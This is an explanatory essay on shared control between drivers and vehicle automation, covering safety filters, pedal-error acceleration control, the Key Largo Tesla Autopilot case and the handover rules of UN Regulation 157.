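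Petermeijer explains the success of AEB in the same way. The computer can fairly easily establish that a crash is about to happen and that hard braking is the best response, and braking does little harm if the crash was coming anyway. Swerving is harder because the computer must also determine that the space beside the car is free and will stay free, and a mistake can turn a rear-end collision into a head-on one. His reasoning therefore supports a disconnected wheel only where the car can check that space reliably, such as beside an empty hard shoulder. On a two-way road, it favours a wheel that the driver can overpower, even though some drivers will then spoil a correct swerve.

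### Blending the driver's input with the machine's

With steer-by-wire, software can divide authority more finely than by connecting or disconnecting the wheel. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, describe the most direct method, a weighted average of what the driver and the machine want:

command = λ × driver's input + (1 − λ) × machine's input

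At λ = 1 the driver has full control, and at λ = 0 the machine does. Designers can fix λ, vary it by rules that depend on the driver's state and the danger, or set it with game theory, which treats the driver and machine as players with their own goals.

Averaging two safe steering inputs can produce an unsafe one. If an obstacle is straight ahead and the driver steers left around it while the machine steers right by the same angle, at λ = 0.5 the car drives straight into it. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, address this problem in remotely operated robots by checking for collisions after blending instead of checking each input separately. In simulation, this reduced the time the robot spent too close to obstacles. People who operated the robot in virtual reality felt safer with this assistance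 than when they controlled the robot alone.

### Safety filters

Such a check is a safety filter. It starts from the driver's input and changes it only as much as necessary to keep the car in a set of safe states. The designer describes that set with a function h, which is positive when the car is safe and zero at the boundary. At every moment, the filter chooses the command u that solves:

minimise (u − driver's input)²

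subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

The constraint limits how fast the car may use up its margin. When the car is far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly, but the allowed rate of decrease approaches zero as h does. If the constraint always holds, h never drops below its starting value multiplied by e^(−γt), so it never becomes negative.

For braking, h can be the spare stopping distance. If d is the distance to a stationary obstacle, v the speed and A the strongest possible braking:

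h = d − v²/(2A)

Suppose the obstacle is 50 metres ahead, the car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), full braking is 8 m/s² and γ is 1 per second. The car needs 39.1 metres to stop, so h is 10.9 metres. If it brakes at a rate a, the distance shrinks by v metres per second, but the stopping distance also shrinks by va/A:

dh/dt = −v + va/A = −25 + 25a/8

The constraint requires −25 + 3.125a ≥ −10.9, so a must be at least 4.5 m/s². The driver can brake harder than this minimum but not more gently, because the filter makes up any shortfall. If the driver isn't braking, the filter applies all 4.5 m/s². If the driver is braking at 3 m/s², it adds 1.5 m/s², and at 6 m/s² it adds nothing.

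Rearranging the constraint gives the required braking at any moment:

a ≥ A(1 − γh/v)

This never exceeds A while h is positive, so the filter never commands more braking than the brakes can deliver. Braking starts when h falls to v/γ. In this example, that happens with 25 metres of spare distance, when the car is 64 metres from the obstacle. At constant speed, that is 1/γ, or one second, before the last moment to brake.

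Choosing γ, like timing AEB, therefore means deciding how early to intervene. With γ at 2 per second, the filter waits until 52 metres and requires only 1 m/s² of braking at 50 metres, but it has to brake harder later if the driver still does nothing. At 0.5 per second, it intervenes at 89 metres, when an attentive driver may be planning to change lanes.

The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. If the road is wet and full braking is only 4 m/s², the car needs 78 metres to stop and was already outside the safe set at 50 metres. The choice of h can also be too narrow. If h is based on spare stopping distance, the filter responds the same way to a driver who is about to swerve as to one who is asleep, because it accounts for braking as the only way to avoid a collision.

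If the steering wheel is mechanically connected to the front wheels, a filter can correct the steering only by moving the steering wheel, which the driver's arms can again resist. Steer-by-wire lets the filter correct the front wheels without moving the steering wheel, but then the car no longer goes where the driver points it, as in the pylon experiment.

Drivers may not mind the car's corrections if they are well designed. The human-centred filter in *Safety with Agency* (2025) learns which states are safe by using experience instead of equations for the car. People tested it in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa, driving near the limit of the car's grip. It made driving safer than no help did, without reducing the drivers' sense of control, and they found it more comfortable and satisfying than a conventional filter. However, racing drivers expect to be at the limit, whereas an emergency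 on the road takes the driver by surprise.

### Calculating when a crash becomes unavoidable

A filter that allows for both braking and swerving needs a safe set that includes every possible escape. Reachability analysis provides one. Let g be positive when the car overlaps an obstacle and negative when it doesn't. For each state of the car, meaning its position, direction, speeds and rate of turning, the method calculates:

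V = the minimum over all possible manoeuvres of (the maximum of g over future time)

As long as V is negative, at least one manoeuvre avoids a collision, so the machine does not need to intervene until V approaches zero. Once V is positive, even the best manoeuvre ends in a collision.

Calculating V exactly is too slow for a realistic car model. In *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control* (2025), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues estimated it from more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by four drivers, which they expanded to 31 million data points. They then used trial and error in simulation to train a program to steer.

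The program's share of the steering depends on two scores between 0 and 1. One, which they call insight, compares the driver's current action with the best available one. The other, which they call ability, measures how much room the situation still leaves, so it rates the situation more than the driver. After an S-shaped function has sharpened both scores, the machine's share is:

w = (1 − insight) × (1 − ability)

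with a fixed minimum. If the sharpened scores are 0.2 and 0.3, w is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. If the driver is already steering well, w stays small even close to the obstacle. The final command is again a weighted average.

In simulations with drivers who responded poorly, the method avoided 93.4% of collisions, compared with 83.7% and 89.2% for two other learning methods. With drivers who responded well, all three avoided every collision, but this method conflicted least with the driver's steering. Zhao and colleagues describe staying out of the unavoidable-collision set as a hard constraint. In training, though, the program only receives a large penalty for violating it, and the 6.6% of collisions it didn't avoid show that the penalty doesn't guarantee compliance.

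Real drivers then tried the system in a steer-by-wire car on a closed road. At 45 km/h, the car detected an obstacle 15 metres ahead, and driver and machine steered around it together. In a more critical version with two drivers, the car avoided every collision with the new method but scraped the obstacle in one driver's case with the comparison method. However, the experimenters tested the comparison method by replaying the drivers' steering from the runs with the new method, so that steering could not respond to what the car did. Braking might also have been enough, since a car travelling at 45 km/h stops in less than 10 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s². The tests show that the method can run fast enough in a real car, but not that it would prevent a collision when swerving is the only way to avoid one.

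### When faulty assistance shifts its own limits

Methods that adapt to the driver can also make a steering fault worse. A car might treat a loose grip on the wheel as a sign that the driver agrees with its steering. If a fault makes the motor pull the wrong way and a distracted driver goes along with it, the grip loosens and the car gives the faulty motor more authority.

Uzun and Yildiz (2026) analyse this problem for a pilot's workload in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*. Their earlier system limited the automation to keep the workload within bounds, but it calculated those bounds from how the flight was actually going. When the automation drifted, the bounds drifted with it, and the system kept accepting the faulty commands.

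The remedy is to run a model of the same pilot flying without help and calculate the bounds from it. A further constraint keeps the real aircraft close to the modelled one. The filter uses the same kind of inequality as the braking example, but it alters the automation's input and leaves the pilot's unchanged. A solution always exists, because switching the automation off satisfies every constraint.

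Uzun and Yildiz tested the filter in a simulated F-16, where a mathematical model of a pilot had to follow a changing pitch angle. They simulated assistance that drifted, froze, worked in reverse or was 35 times too strong. Compared with the pilot model alone, these faults increased the tracking error by 8% to 77% without the filter and by at most about 11% with it. But the filter also restrained assistance that was working properly, so that it reduced the error by only 13% instead of 30%.

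That restraint would be a serious drawback in an emergency swerve. The method protects a competent pilot from a bad machine by keeping the aircraft close to the path the pilot alone would have taken. If a distracted driver is heading for a stopped lorry, a filter that keeps the car close to the driver's own path would block the swerve that could save the driver.

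## Pedal errors, where the driver's override is the mistake

In many cars, a driver can cancel automatic emergency braking (AEB) by flooring the accelerator. This works only if drivers know which pedal they are pressing. A driver who presses the accelerator while trying to brake gives the same signal, and the harder they press to stop the car, the more it looks like a deliberate override.

Engineers use the terms pedal misapplication and pedal error for pressing the accelerator when meaning to brake. Suppose a driver does this while rolling into a parking space. The car surges forward, and the driver, sure that the foot is on the brake, concludes that the brake isn't working and presses harder. Within about a second the pedal is on the floor, and any system that yields to the driver's override stops helping.

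In Inagaki and Sheridan's terms, the driver both fails to act, by not braking, and takes a wrong action, by accelerating. Unlike a driver whose lane change the car blocks, this driver is trying to slow down, so cutting the power carries out the driver's intention even though it overrides the pedal. The usual objection to hard protection, that the driver may have a good reason, therefore does not apply if the car has correctly identified the press as a mistake.

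Older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than other generations to press the wrong pedal, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*. In British crash data, seven out of eight pedal errors involved cars with automatic gearboxes. The relative risk depends on how common automatics are. Assuming all cars are used equally, pedal errors would be seven times as likely in an automatic as in a manual if half of all cars were automatic, and 14 times as likely if a third were.

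### Telling a mistake from an intention

A car can't detect what the driver believes, but it can check whether the press makes sense in the situation:

| Clue | Why it suggests a mistake | When a driver does it on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The car is stationary or moving at walking pace | Parking requires many switches between the pedals | Pulling out into traffic |
| There is an obstacle close ahead | Accelerating would cause a crash | Steering around the obstacle at the last moment |
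| The driver presses the pedal very fast | Frightened drivers stamp on what they think is the brake | Using a short gap in traffic |
| The driver presses the pedal to the floor | The driver presses harder when the car doesn't slow down | Overtaking, or climbing a steep ramp |
| The steering wheel is straight and the indicator is off | The driver doesn't seem to be going around the obstacle | Many drivers forget to indicate |

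Each clue can also occur in ordinary driving, so a designer can require several at once. Suppose three clues are each present in 90% of pedal errors and in 5% of ordinary starts. If they are independent, all three are present in 73% of pedal errors and in one ordinary start in 8,000. For someone who sets off ten times a day, that means one false activation in a little over two years. False activations would probably be more frequent in practice, because the clues are not independent. A driver hurrying into a gap, for example, presses the pedal both fast and far.

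A false activation can be dangerous. If the car cuts the power while the driver is pulling out across a main road, it leaves them in the path of traffic.

### Warn, cut the power or brake

A warning helps less with a pedal error than with most other mistakes. The driver believes they are already braking, so an alarm or the word "brake" is likely to make them press the same pedal harder. A message saying that the accelerator is down would be more useful, but the driver rarely has time to read it.

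Suppose a car is standing 3 metres from a wall and accelerates at 3 m/s² when the driver floors the accelerator. It hits the wall 1.4 seconds later at 15 km/h. If the software cuts the power after 0.3 seconds, the car has moved 14 centimetres and is rolling at about 3 km/h. If it doesn't brake, it may still reach the wall, especially on a slope or if an automatic gearbox keeps it creeping. If it also brakes at 8 m/s², it stops within another 5 centimetres.

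Braking is therefore the most effective response, but it is also the hardest for a driver to override when the car is wrong. The extreme case is a driver trapped on a railway crossing between closed barriers, who has to drive through one to escape a train. The car is stationary, the barrier is a few metres ahead, the steering wheel is straight and the driver floors the accelerator. This looks exactly like a pedal error, but stopping the car could kill the driver.

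One solution is to limit the power without applying the brakes, so that the car can still push slowly through a barrier. Another is to let the driver insist, for example by lifting the foot and pressing again. But a driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake may do the same, thinking the brakes have failed, just as people pump a brake pedal that feels soft. The system could also accept the override if the driver keeps the pedal down for several seconds, but a driver who still believes it is the brake will keep it down too, and the car would then drive into the wall.

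A good override is an action that nobody would take while trying to brake. Switching on the indicator is better evidence that the driver means to override the car than flooring the accelerator, because a driver may floor the accelerator after mistaking it for the brake. A separate button would be better still, but a driver trying to get out of the way of an approaching train may not remember where the button is.

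### The UN regulation

Japan proposed an international rule on pedal errors because its drivers are ageing. The resulting UN Regulation 175 on "acceleration control for pedal error" came into force on 23 June 2025, according to a notice from the United Nations (2025). It covers systems that detect objects in front of and behind the car and prevent sudden unwanted acceleration towards them. The first version applied only to passenger cars with automatic gearboxes. An amended version, in force since 11 January 2026, adds light goods vehicles and performance requirements for further scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Entry into force* (2026).

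After entry into force, each country still decides whether to require carmakers to fit the system. Japan's transport ministry has announced that it will require the system in new models of cars with automatic transmissions from September 2028. Japan was already encouraging carmakers through its car assessment programme, which rates models on sale. The programme tests devices that suppress acceleration after a pedal error, according to the Japan Automobile Research Institute's *JARI Research Journal* (2023).

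The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate test methods for these systems. In one, according to the scope published by the British standards body BSI, a stationary car accelerates in a straight line towards another car, forwards or in reverse, as if the driver had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. The test measures how well the car avoids the collision or reduces its severity. In a draft companion test, the car creeps towards a pedestrian.

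These tests reproduce the situations where a pedal error is easiest to recognise. A driver who presses the wrong pedal at 50 km/h while approaching a queue is harder to distinguish from one who is about to overtake. A car could pass both tests and still stop a driver who has good reason to accelerate, so tests for false activation are also needed.

Crash statistics are a poor measure of the benefit. Usually nobody files a report when the system stops a car short of a wall, and after a crash, investigators often rely on the driver's own account to establish which pedal the driver meant to press.

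Experts are still drafting a global technical regulation on the same subject. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error* (2026) gives the agenda for a May 2026 meeting, which included a list of cars that already have such systems and an update on research in Korea.

### The Key Largo crash

A driver can also press the accelerator on purpose without intending everything the software infers from it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane country road in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which combined adaptive cruise control with automatic steering but required the driver to watch the road. The cruise control limited the car to 45 mph (72 km/h) on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph (100 km/h) while the car continued to steer.

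He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction, and the car went past the stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a dispute over the effect of a light press on the accelerator. McGee did not confuse the pedals and never pressed the accelerator more than 20% of the way down. Both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged at that level, but they disagreed about whether exceeding the cruise control's speed limit had disabled Autopilot's speed control and the separate AEB system.

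About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard showed McGee a message that the cruise control would not brake. The car then travelled another 1.3 to 1.8 km at between 45 and 62 mph. It detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and never applied the emergency brakes, although its collision warning and automatic emergency braking could work at up to 90 mph. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash and gave a visual alert, but no cause was recorded.

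At that point the Tahoe was about 46 metres away. If McGee had braked at 8 m/s² from that instant, he would still have hit it at about 22 km/h. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds would have left him 4 metres to brake.

### What the two sides said about the override

Tesla argued that McGee had taken over from the car. *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (Michigan Public, 2025) quotes the company's statement to NPR that he was searching for his phone while "pressing the accelerator, speeding and overriding the car's system". McGee had told the emergency operator that he wasn't looking. He testified that he knew it was his job, not the car's, to react to a stop sign, and agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away.

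The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let Autopilot run on a road it wasn't designed for, had not monitored the driver's attention well enough, and should have made the car warn him or brake. McGee's record with the system supported the second point. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched it on again. He also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

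That expectation helped bring the case before a jury. Judge Beth Bloom held that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but let the claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed.

The plaintiffs' expert, Alan Moore, acknowledged that he had never conclusively said that automatic emergency braking should have activated. Both sides accepted that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and hit the Tahoe even in a car without Autopilot.

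Tesla's supporters overstate the override argument. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups, asserts that McGee "overrode every safety feature". But the court's order treats it as undisputed that the car was still steering, and as disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic emergency braking.

McGee pressed the accelerator because he wanted to go faster than 45 mph, not because he had decided the car shouldn't brake for the parked car, which he hadn't noticed. If the press also switched off the braking, it had an effect he hadn't considered. The car was left steering itself with nobody ready to brake. It did not brake at all at Key Largo, even though automatic steering was on and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said in 2016 that the car could brake earlier in that mode, because the computer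 would know the car's path and wouldn't have to allow for a swerve by the driver.

The Chamber has a better argument about the alternatives. It says the plaintiffs wanted three additions: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. It argues that none was standard in 2019, and that the last would have made cars brake for phantom threats and perhaps be hit from behind. This objection is weaker against an audible warning, which leaves the driver in control. The manual gave the collision warning's range as up to 525 feet (160 metres), which a car covers in almost six seconds at 62 mph. At that speed, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 90 metres to stop. These figures don't establish whether the car could have recognised the danger that early.

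### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. McGee was not a defendant because the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled (Fortune, 2025). The damages against Tesla were $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in all (Jalopnik, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*).

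The division of responsibility fits the principle that responsibility should follow authority and ability. McGee could have prevented the crash by looking up, and Tesla had decided what the car would do when he didn't. The plaintiffs also complained about the warnings, the driver monitoring and the roads on which Autopilot was available. The 33% is therefore a judgement on Tesla's conduct as a whole, and the verdict does not establish a rule that a car must brake while its driver is pressing the accelerator.

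Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla was urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, had caused the crash.

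### A floored pedal in Texas

A crash in June 2026 raises the same dispute with a much stronger signal. A Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Harris County, Texas, and killed Martha Avila, 76. IBTimes UK's *Tesla's Missing Autopilot Data Showed It Detected A Hazard Before Fatal Crash* reports that the driver told investigators Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) was on, and that Avila's family blames the software. A Tesla vice president replied that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down before and after the crash.

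Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) is apparently about the same crash. In a reader's comment on it, Nkozi Knight argues that a driver who commands full acceleration can't then shift the main blame to the car. That is persuasive if the driver meant to accelerate. But a driver who mistook the accelerator for the brake would produce the same pedal data that Tesla has described, and would have every reason to keep pressing after hitting a house. Knight also asks whether the car detected the end of the drivable space, which matters whichever pedal the driver meant to press.

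## Taking the wheel back from an automated driving system

McGee's car was steering itself at Key Largo, but he still had to watch the road. An automated driving system, by contrast, does all the driving for a stretch of road, so the person at the wheel may watch a film. Because the system starts out in control, its designers have to decide when the driver may take over, when the driver must, and whether the car can ever block a takeover.

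*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers these questions for automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself in its lane at up to 130 km/h. The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, so the country road in Key Largo would not have qualified.

### From the request to a standstill

A handover begins with a transition demand, the car's request that the driver take over. Some reasons for the request are known in advance, such as reaching the driver's motorway exit. Others arise on the way, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, and the car must make the request as soon as it detects them.

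| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, switches off films and games on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and adds one that the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver hasn't taken over, begins a controlled stop with the hazard lights on |

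The controlled stop is a minimum risk manoeuvre. The 10 seconds are a lower limit, so a manufacturer can give drivers longer. After a severe failure, such as a loss of braking, the car may begin to stop immediately.

A car travelling at a steady 130 km/h covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. Under the regulation, it should slow down by no more than 4 m/s² if possible, and stopping at that rate takes another 163 metres and nine seconds. When the car knows about an event in advance, it must be able to stop before reaching it even if the driver never responds, so it has to make the request at least 524 metres ahead. If a load falls off the lorry in front, the car doesn't have that distance and has to brake hard or swerve by itself, whatever the driver is doing.

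Systems approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the controlled stop, so that the car can reach the hard shoulder if traffic allows. Otherwise the car stops in its own lane, where it obstructs the traffic behind. The driver can end the manoeuvre by taking over. If the car comes to a standstill, the system switches off and stays off until the driver restarts the engine.

The car also has to check that someone is able to take over. Throughout the journey, it monitors whether the driver is in the seat, wearing a seat belt and available. To treat the driver as available, it needs at least two signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement. After a request, it can hand over control once the driver is holding the wheel and seems attentive, which means looking mainly at the road ahead, looking in the mirrors, or turning the head towards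 the driving task.

This check shows where drivers are looking, but not what they have understood. Someone who looks up from a film passes as soon as their gaze settles on the road, even if they haven't noticed the motorcycle in the next lane.

### What the driver can override

Drivers don't have to wait for a request. Under Regulation 157, their inputs have different effects:

| Driver's input | Effect on steering or speed | Effect on the automation |
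|---|---|---|
| Steering above a set force and duration | The driver's steering prevails | Switches off if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Braking harder than the system | The driver's braking prevails | Switches off if the driver is holding the wheel; otherwise the car asks the driver to take over |
| Accelerating | The driver's input may prevail, but the system must still meet its safety requirements | Switches off if the driver overrides it while holding the wheel; otherwise the car asks the driver to take over |
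| Indicating | None required | The car asks the driver to take over |
| Using the off switch | The driver has to steer and control the speed | Switches off, as long as the driver has control of the steering |

The force needed to override the steering has to be higher when the driver seems less attentive, so that a knee or a sleeping driver's arm is less likely to switch the automation off by accident.

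Under Regulation 157, pressing the accelerator must not leave the driver with a car that steers itself but no longer avoids the vehicle ahead. This rule addresses the central problem in the Key Largo case.

### When the car may keep control

According to the regulation's introduction, drivers can override the system at any time, but two of the detailed rules allow exceptions. The system may reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's steering, braking or accelerating if it detects that this input would cause an imminent collision. It may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger of a collision has passed.

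"Imminent" is defined here, unlike in the American rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB). A collision is imminent if the car can't avoid it by braking at less than 5 m/s². At 100 km/h, a collision with a stationary car is imminent when that car is less than 77 metres ahead. A collision with a lorry alongside can also be imminent, because gentle braking won't help if the driver steers towards it.

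If a driver wakes with a start and jerks the wheel, the car may ignore the steering completely, which is hard protection. The regulation permits this but doesn't require it, so two approved cars can respond differently to the same jerk. The car could also block a swerve that the driver needs to make, as in the petrol tanker example.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises the supplements to the regulation up to June 2025, which mainly concern lane changes, electromagnetic interference and restarting the system. None of the summaries includes a change to the override rules. In May 2026 the UK proposed replacing "override" with "deactivate" in the introduction, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). This change would remove the conflict with the rule on suppressing inputs. But promising that drivers can deactivate the system at any time would still conflict with the rule that lets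 the car delay deactivation in an emergency.

### What the Vienna Convention allows

Article 13 of the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, often called the Vienna Convention, requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances, and Article 8 requires them to be able to control their vehicles at all times. A driver watching a film at 130 km/h doesn't obviously meet either requirement, and neither does a driver whose steering input the car has just suppressed.

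Under an amendment to Article 8 of the Convention, in force since March 2016, a driving system satisfies Articles 8 and 13 if it meets the international technical rules for vehicles, such as the UN regulations. A system that doesn't meet those rules must let the driver override it or switch it off. Regulation 157 can therefore allow a car to suppress a driver's dangerous input without breaching Article 13. The engineers of the HAVEit project did not have this option around 2010.

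A second amendment, Article 34bis, took effect in July 2022. The Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and under the new article an automated driving system meets this requirement while it is in use. The system must comply with the technical rules and with national law on its operation. The exemption applies only within the country whose law permits it.

### Driver assistance and the newest UN rules

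UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which can also steer and control speed for long periods. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, these systems support the driver but don't replace them. The driver has to supervise the system and do whatever it doesn't do. Only an automated driving system may allow the driver to disengage from driving.

A driver using an assistance system therefore can't count on 10 seconds' notice. They remain responsible for driving and may have to correct a mistake at once. This becomes harder as assistance systems do more. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that permit previously restricted features. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, calls the resulting technology risky in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026).

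The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They include a new UN regulation, provisionally numbered 185, which is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027.

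The new rules mostly prescribe results rather than the specific times and decelerations set by Regulation 157. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must present evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and that it manages transitions between automated and manual control.

The new rules also distinguish systems that rely on a "fallback user", who must take over on request, from those that never need one. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by AUTOCRYPT, which sells security software for cars, reports that a system with a fallback user must check that this person is ready before transferring control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state.

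The drafters want to improve the readiness check, according to working papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). One paper divides the area that matters for driving into zones, including the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. The driver may need to have looked at one zone or several, depending on the system and the traffic. A driver about to change lanes could then fail the check by looking only at the road ahead. The rules on when a driver may switch the system off could also change, because the drafters have listed deactivation among the provisions to amend or improve.

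### How long drivers need

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take hold of the wheel, at least in a simulator. In *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020) asked 16 people at the University of Leeds to take over after five minutes of automated motorway driving. Until then, they had been searching for arrows on a laptop beside them, so they weren't watching the road.

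When a recorded voice asked participants to take over, they needed five seconds on average to put their hands on the wheel and press a button. The fastest 5% took less than 2.7 seconds and the slowest 5% more than 8 seconds. When participants began the handover themselves, they took 9.5 seconds on average after putting aside the task they had been doing, and the slowest 5% took more than 33 seconds. Many held the wheel for a moment before pressing the button.

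Nobody was under time pressure, so these figures don't indicate how fast people would react in an emergency, but they do suggest that a short takeover time isn't always a good sign. Maggi and colleagues think the slower drivers were using the time to assess the traffic and their own readiness. They cite Gold and colleagues, who argued that a longer takeover time might indicate a better response. They also cite Eriksson and Stanton, who found that results varied enormously between studies of takeover times and expected most handovers to be free of time pressure as systems became more reliable.

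Earlier experiments cited by Maggi and colleagues found that drivers can need up to 15 seconds after taking over to steady the car's path. At 130 km/h, the car travels 542 metres in that time. If a driver responds after nine seconds, Regulation 157 lets the car hand over control immediately, even though the driver may then steer badly for several hundred metres.

### Who should hold the wheel during the handover

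Instead of releasing the wheel all at once, the car could let go gradually. Regulation 157 allows this, because the car may keep correcting the steering after deactivation and reduce its help step by step. Maggi and colleagues compared four ways of doing it:

| Handover | For 2, 7 or 15 seconds after the driver requests control | During the lane change that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | No help | No help |
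| Delayed | Strong lane keeping | No help |
| Delayed and assisted | Strong lane keeping | The wheel resists if a car is in the blind spot |
| Assisted | Help only if the car is leaving its lane | The wheel resists if a car is in the blind spot |

Each participant made 12 handovers, three of each type. They only had to steer, because cruise control kept managing the speed. In some trials the voice asked them to take over, while in others they had to start the handover themselves after 280 arrow searches.

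Maggi and colleagues conclude that the car should keep more authority when it begins the handover, but that doing so harms performance and comfort when the driver begins it. Their measurements support only part of this:

| Measurement | Driver began the handover | Car began the handover | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering effort against strong lane keeping | 146 | 100 | Yes |
| Steering effort with weak help or none | 92 | 87 | No |
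| Time looking at the road with strong lane keeping | 74% | 65% | No |
| Variation in lane position once the driver had full control | 0.34 m | 0.36 m | No |
| Comfort rating out of 10 | 6.4 | 6.7 | No |

The clearest result is that drivers who had begun the handover pushed harder against strong lane keeping, which makes sense because they had decided to steer while the car was still steering for them. This shows a conflict over steering, but it doesn't show that the conflict made anyone drive worse. Comfort hardly differed.

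When the car began the handover, drivers tended to let it keep steering. This could give them time to look around, but it could also leave them unprepared. With the delayed handover, half of the participants varied more in their lane position after the help ended. Maggi and colleagues suspect that these drivers thought the car was still in charge. The two types of handover that kept helping during the lane change reduced this problem. The results are evidence against having the car hold the wheel firmly and then release it suddenly, even when the car begins the handover.

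The participants were also poor judges of who was in control. They rated their own steering authority about the same whatever the car did, with an average of 5.1 out of 7.

More time before the lane change made a larger difference. With 15 seconds, the crash rate was 50% lower than with 2 seconds and 32.5% lower than with 7 seconds. This effect came from time rather than any one type of handover, so drivers may have benefited simply from having their hands on the wheel for longer. The simulator's single screen made it hard to check the blind spot. Some drivers still struggled to understand the resisting wheel after 15 seconds.

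The study had 16 participants, so it could easily have missed moderate effects. They took over because a task counter had reached 280, and may have behaved differently from drivers who take over because something on the road worries them.

### The driver who is asleep, ill or drunk

A car approved under Regulation 157 has to react if its driver falls asleep or loses consciousness, but not immediately. It may treat the driver as available for up to 30 seconds after the last sign that they are. It then warns the driver for up to 15 seconds before asking them to take over, and waits at least 10 more before it begins to stop. If the steps took 30, 15 and 10 seconds, the car would begin to stop 55 seconds after the driver fell asleep, having covered almost 2 km at 130 km/h. This delay is acceptable as long as the automation works, because the car is driving itself throughout.

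A driver who wakes up confused and grabs the wheel is a harder case. If the driver's eyes are still closed, the car can require more force on the wheel before it hands over control. But once drivers are looking at the road, they count as attentive under the regulation, even if they are still half asleep. A drunk driver who is looking at the road also counts as attentive, because the check covers gaze and head movement, not blood alcohol or judgement.

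A drunk driver can also take over by holding the wheel and using the off switch, which has to work unless an emergency manoeuvre or a severe failure is in progress. Outside those cases, the car may resist a driver's input only when that input would cause an imminent collision. It can stop a drunk driver from steering into a lorry, but not from taking over and driving home. Automatic emergency braking and the car's other emergency systems must stay on after the handover.

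The law deals with this mainly by regulating the driver. In Australia, ministers have decided that users of such systems will need a licence and must obey the usual limits on alcohol and drugs, according to the National Transport Commission's *How people will interact with an Automated Driving System*. Users will also have a new duty to respond when the car signals them to take over. This duty would require a user who is already breaking the law by being over the alcohol limit to start driving.

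The argument for letting the car refuse to hand over control is stronger here than in most emergencies. The car is already driving, and if it meets the standard of a competent and careful driver, it is the safer of the two. There is also more time to decide who should steer. An emergency swerve leaves about a second, but here the car can keep driving while it checks the driver again, or stop if it reaches its limits.

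A refusal can still be a mistake. Suppose drivers try to take over 10,000 times and are unfit on 20 of those occasions. A camera detects 90% of unfit drivers and wrongly classifies 1% of fit ones as unfit. The car refuses 18 unfit drivers and about 100 fit ones, so only about 15% of its refusals are justified.

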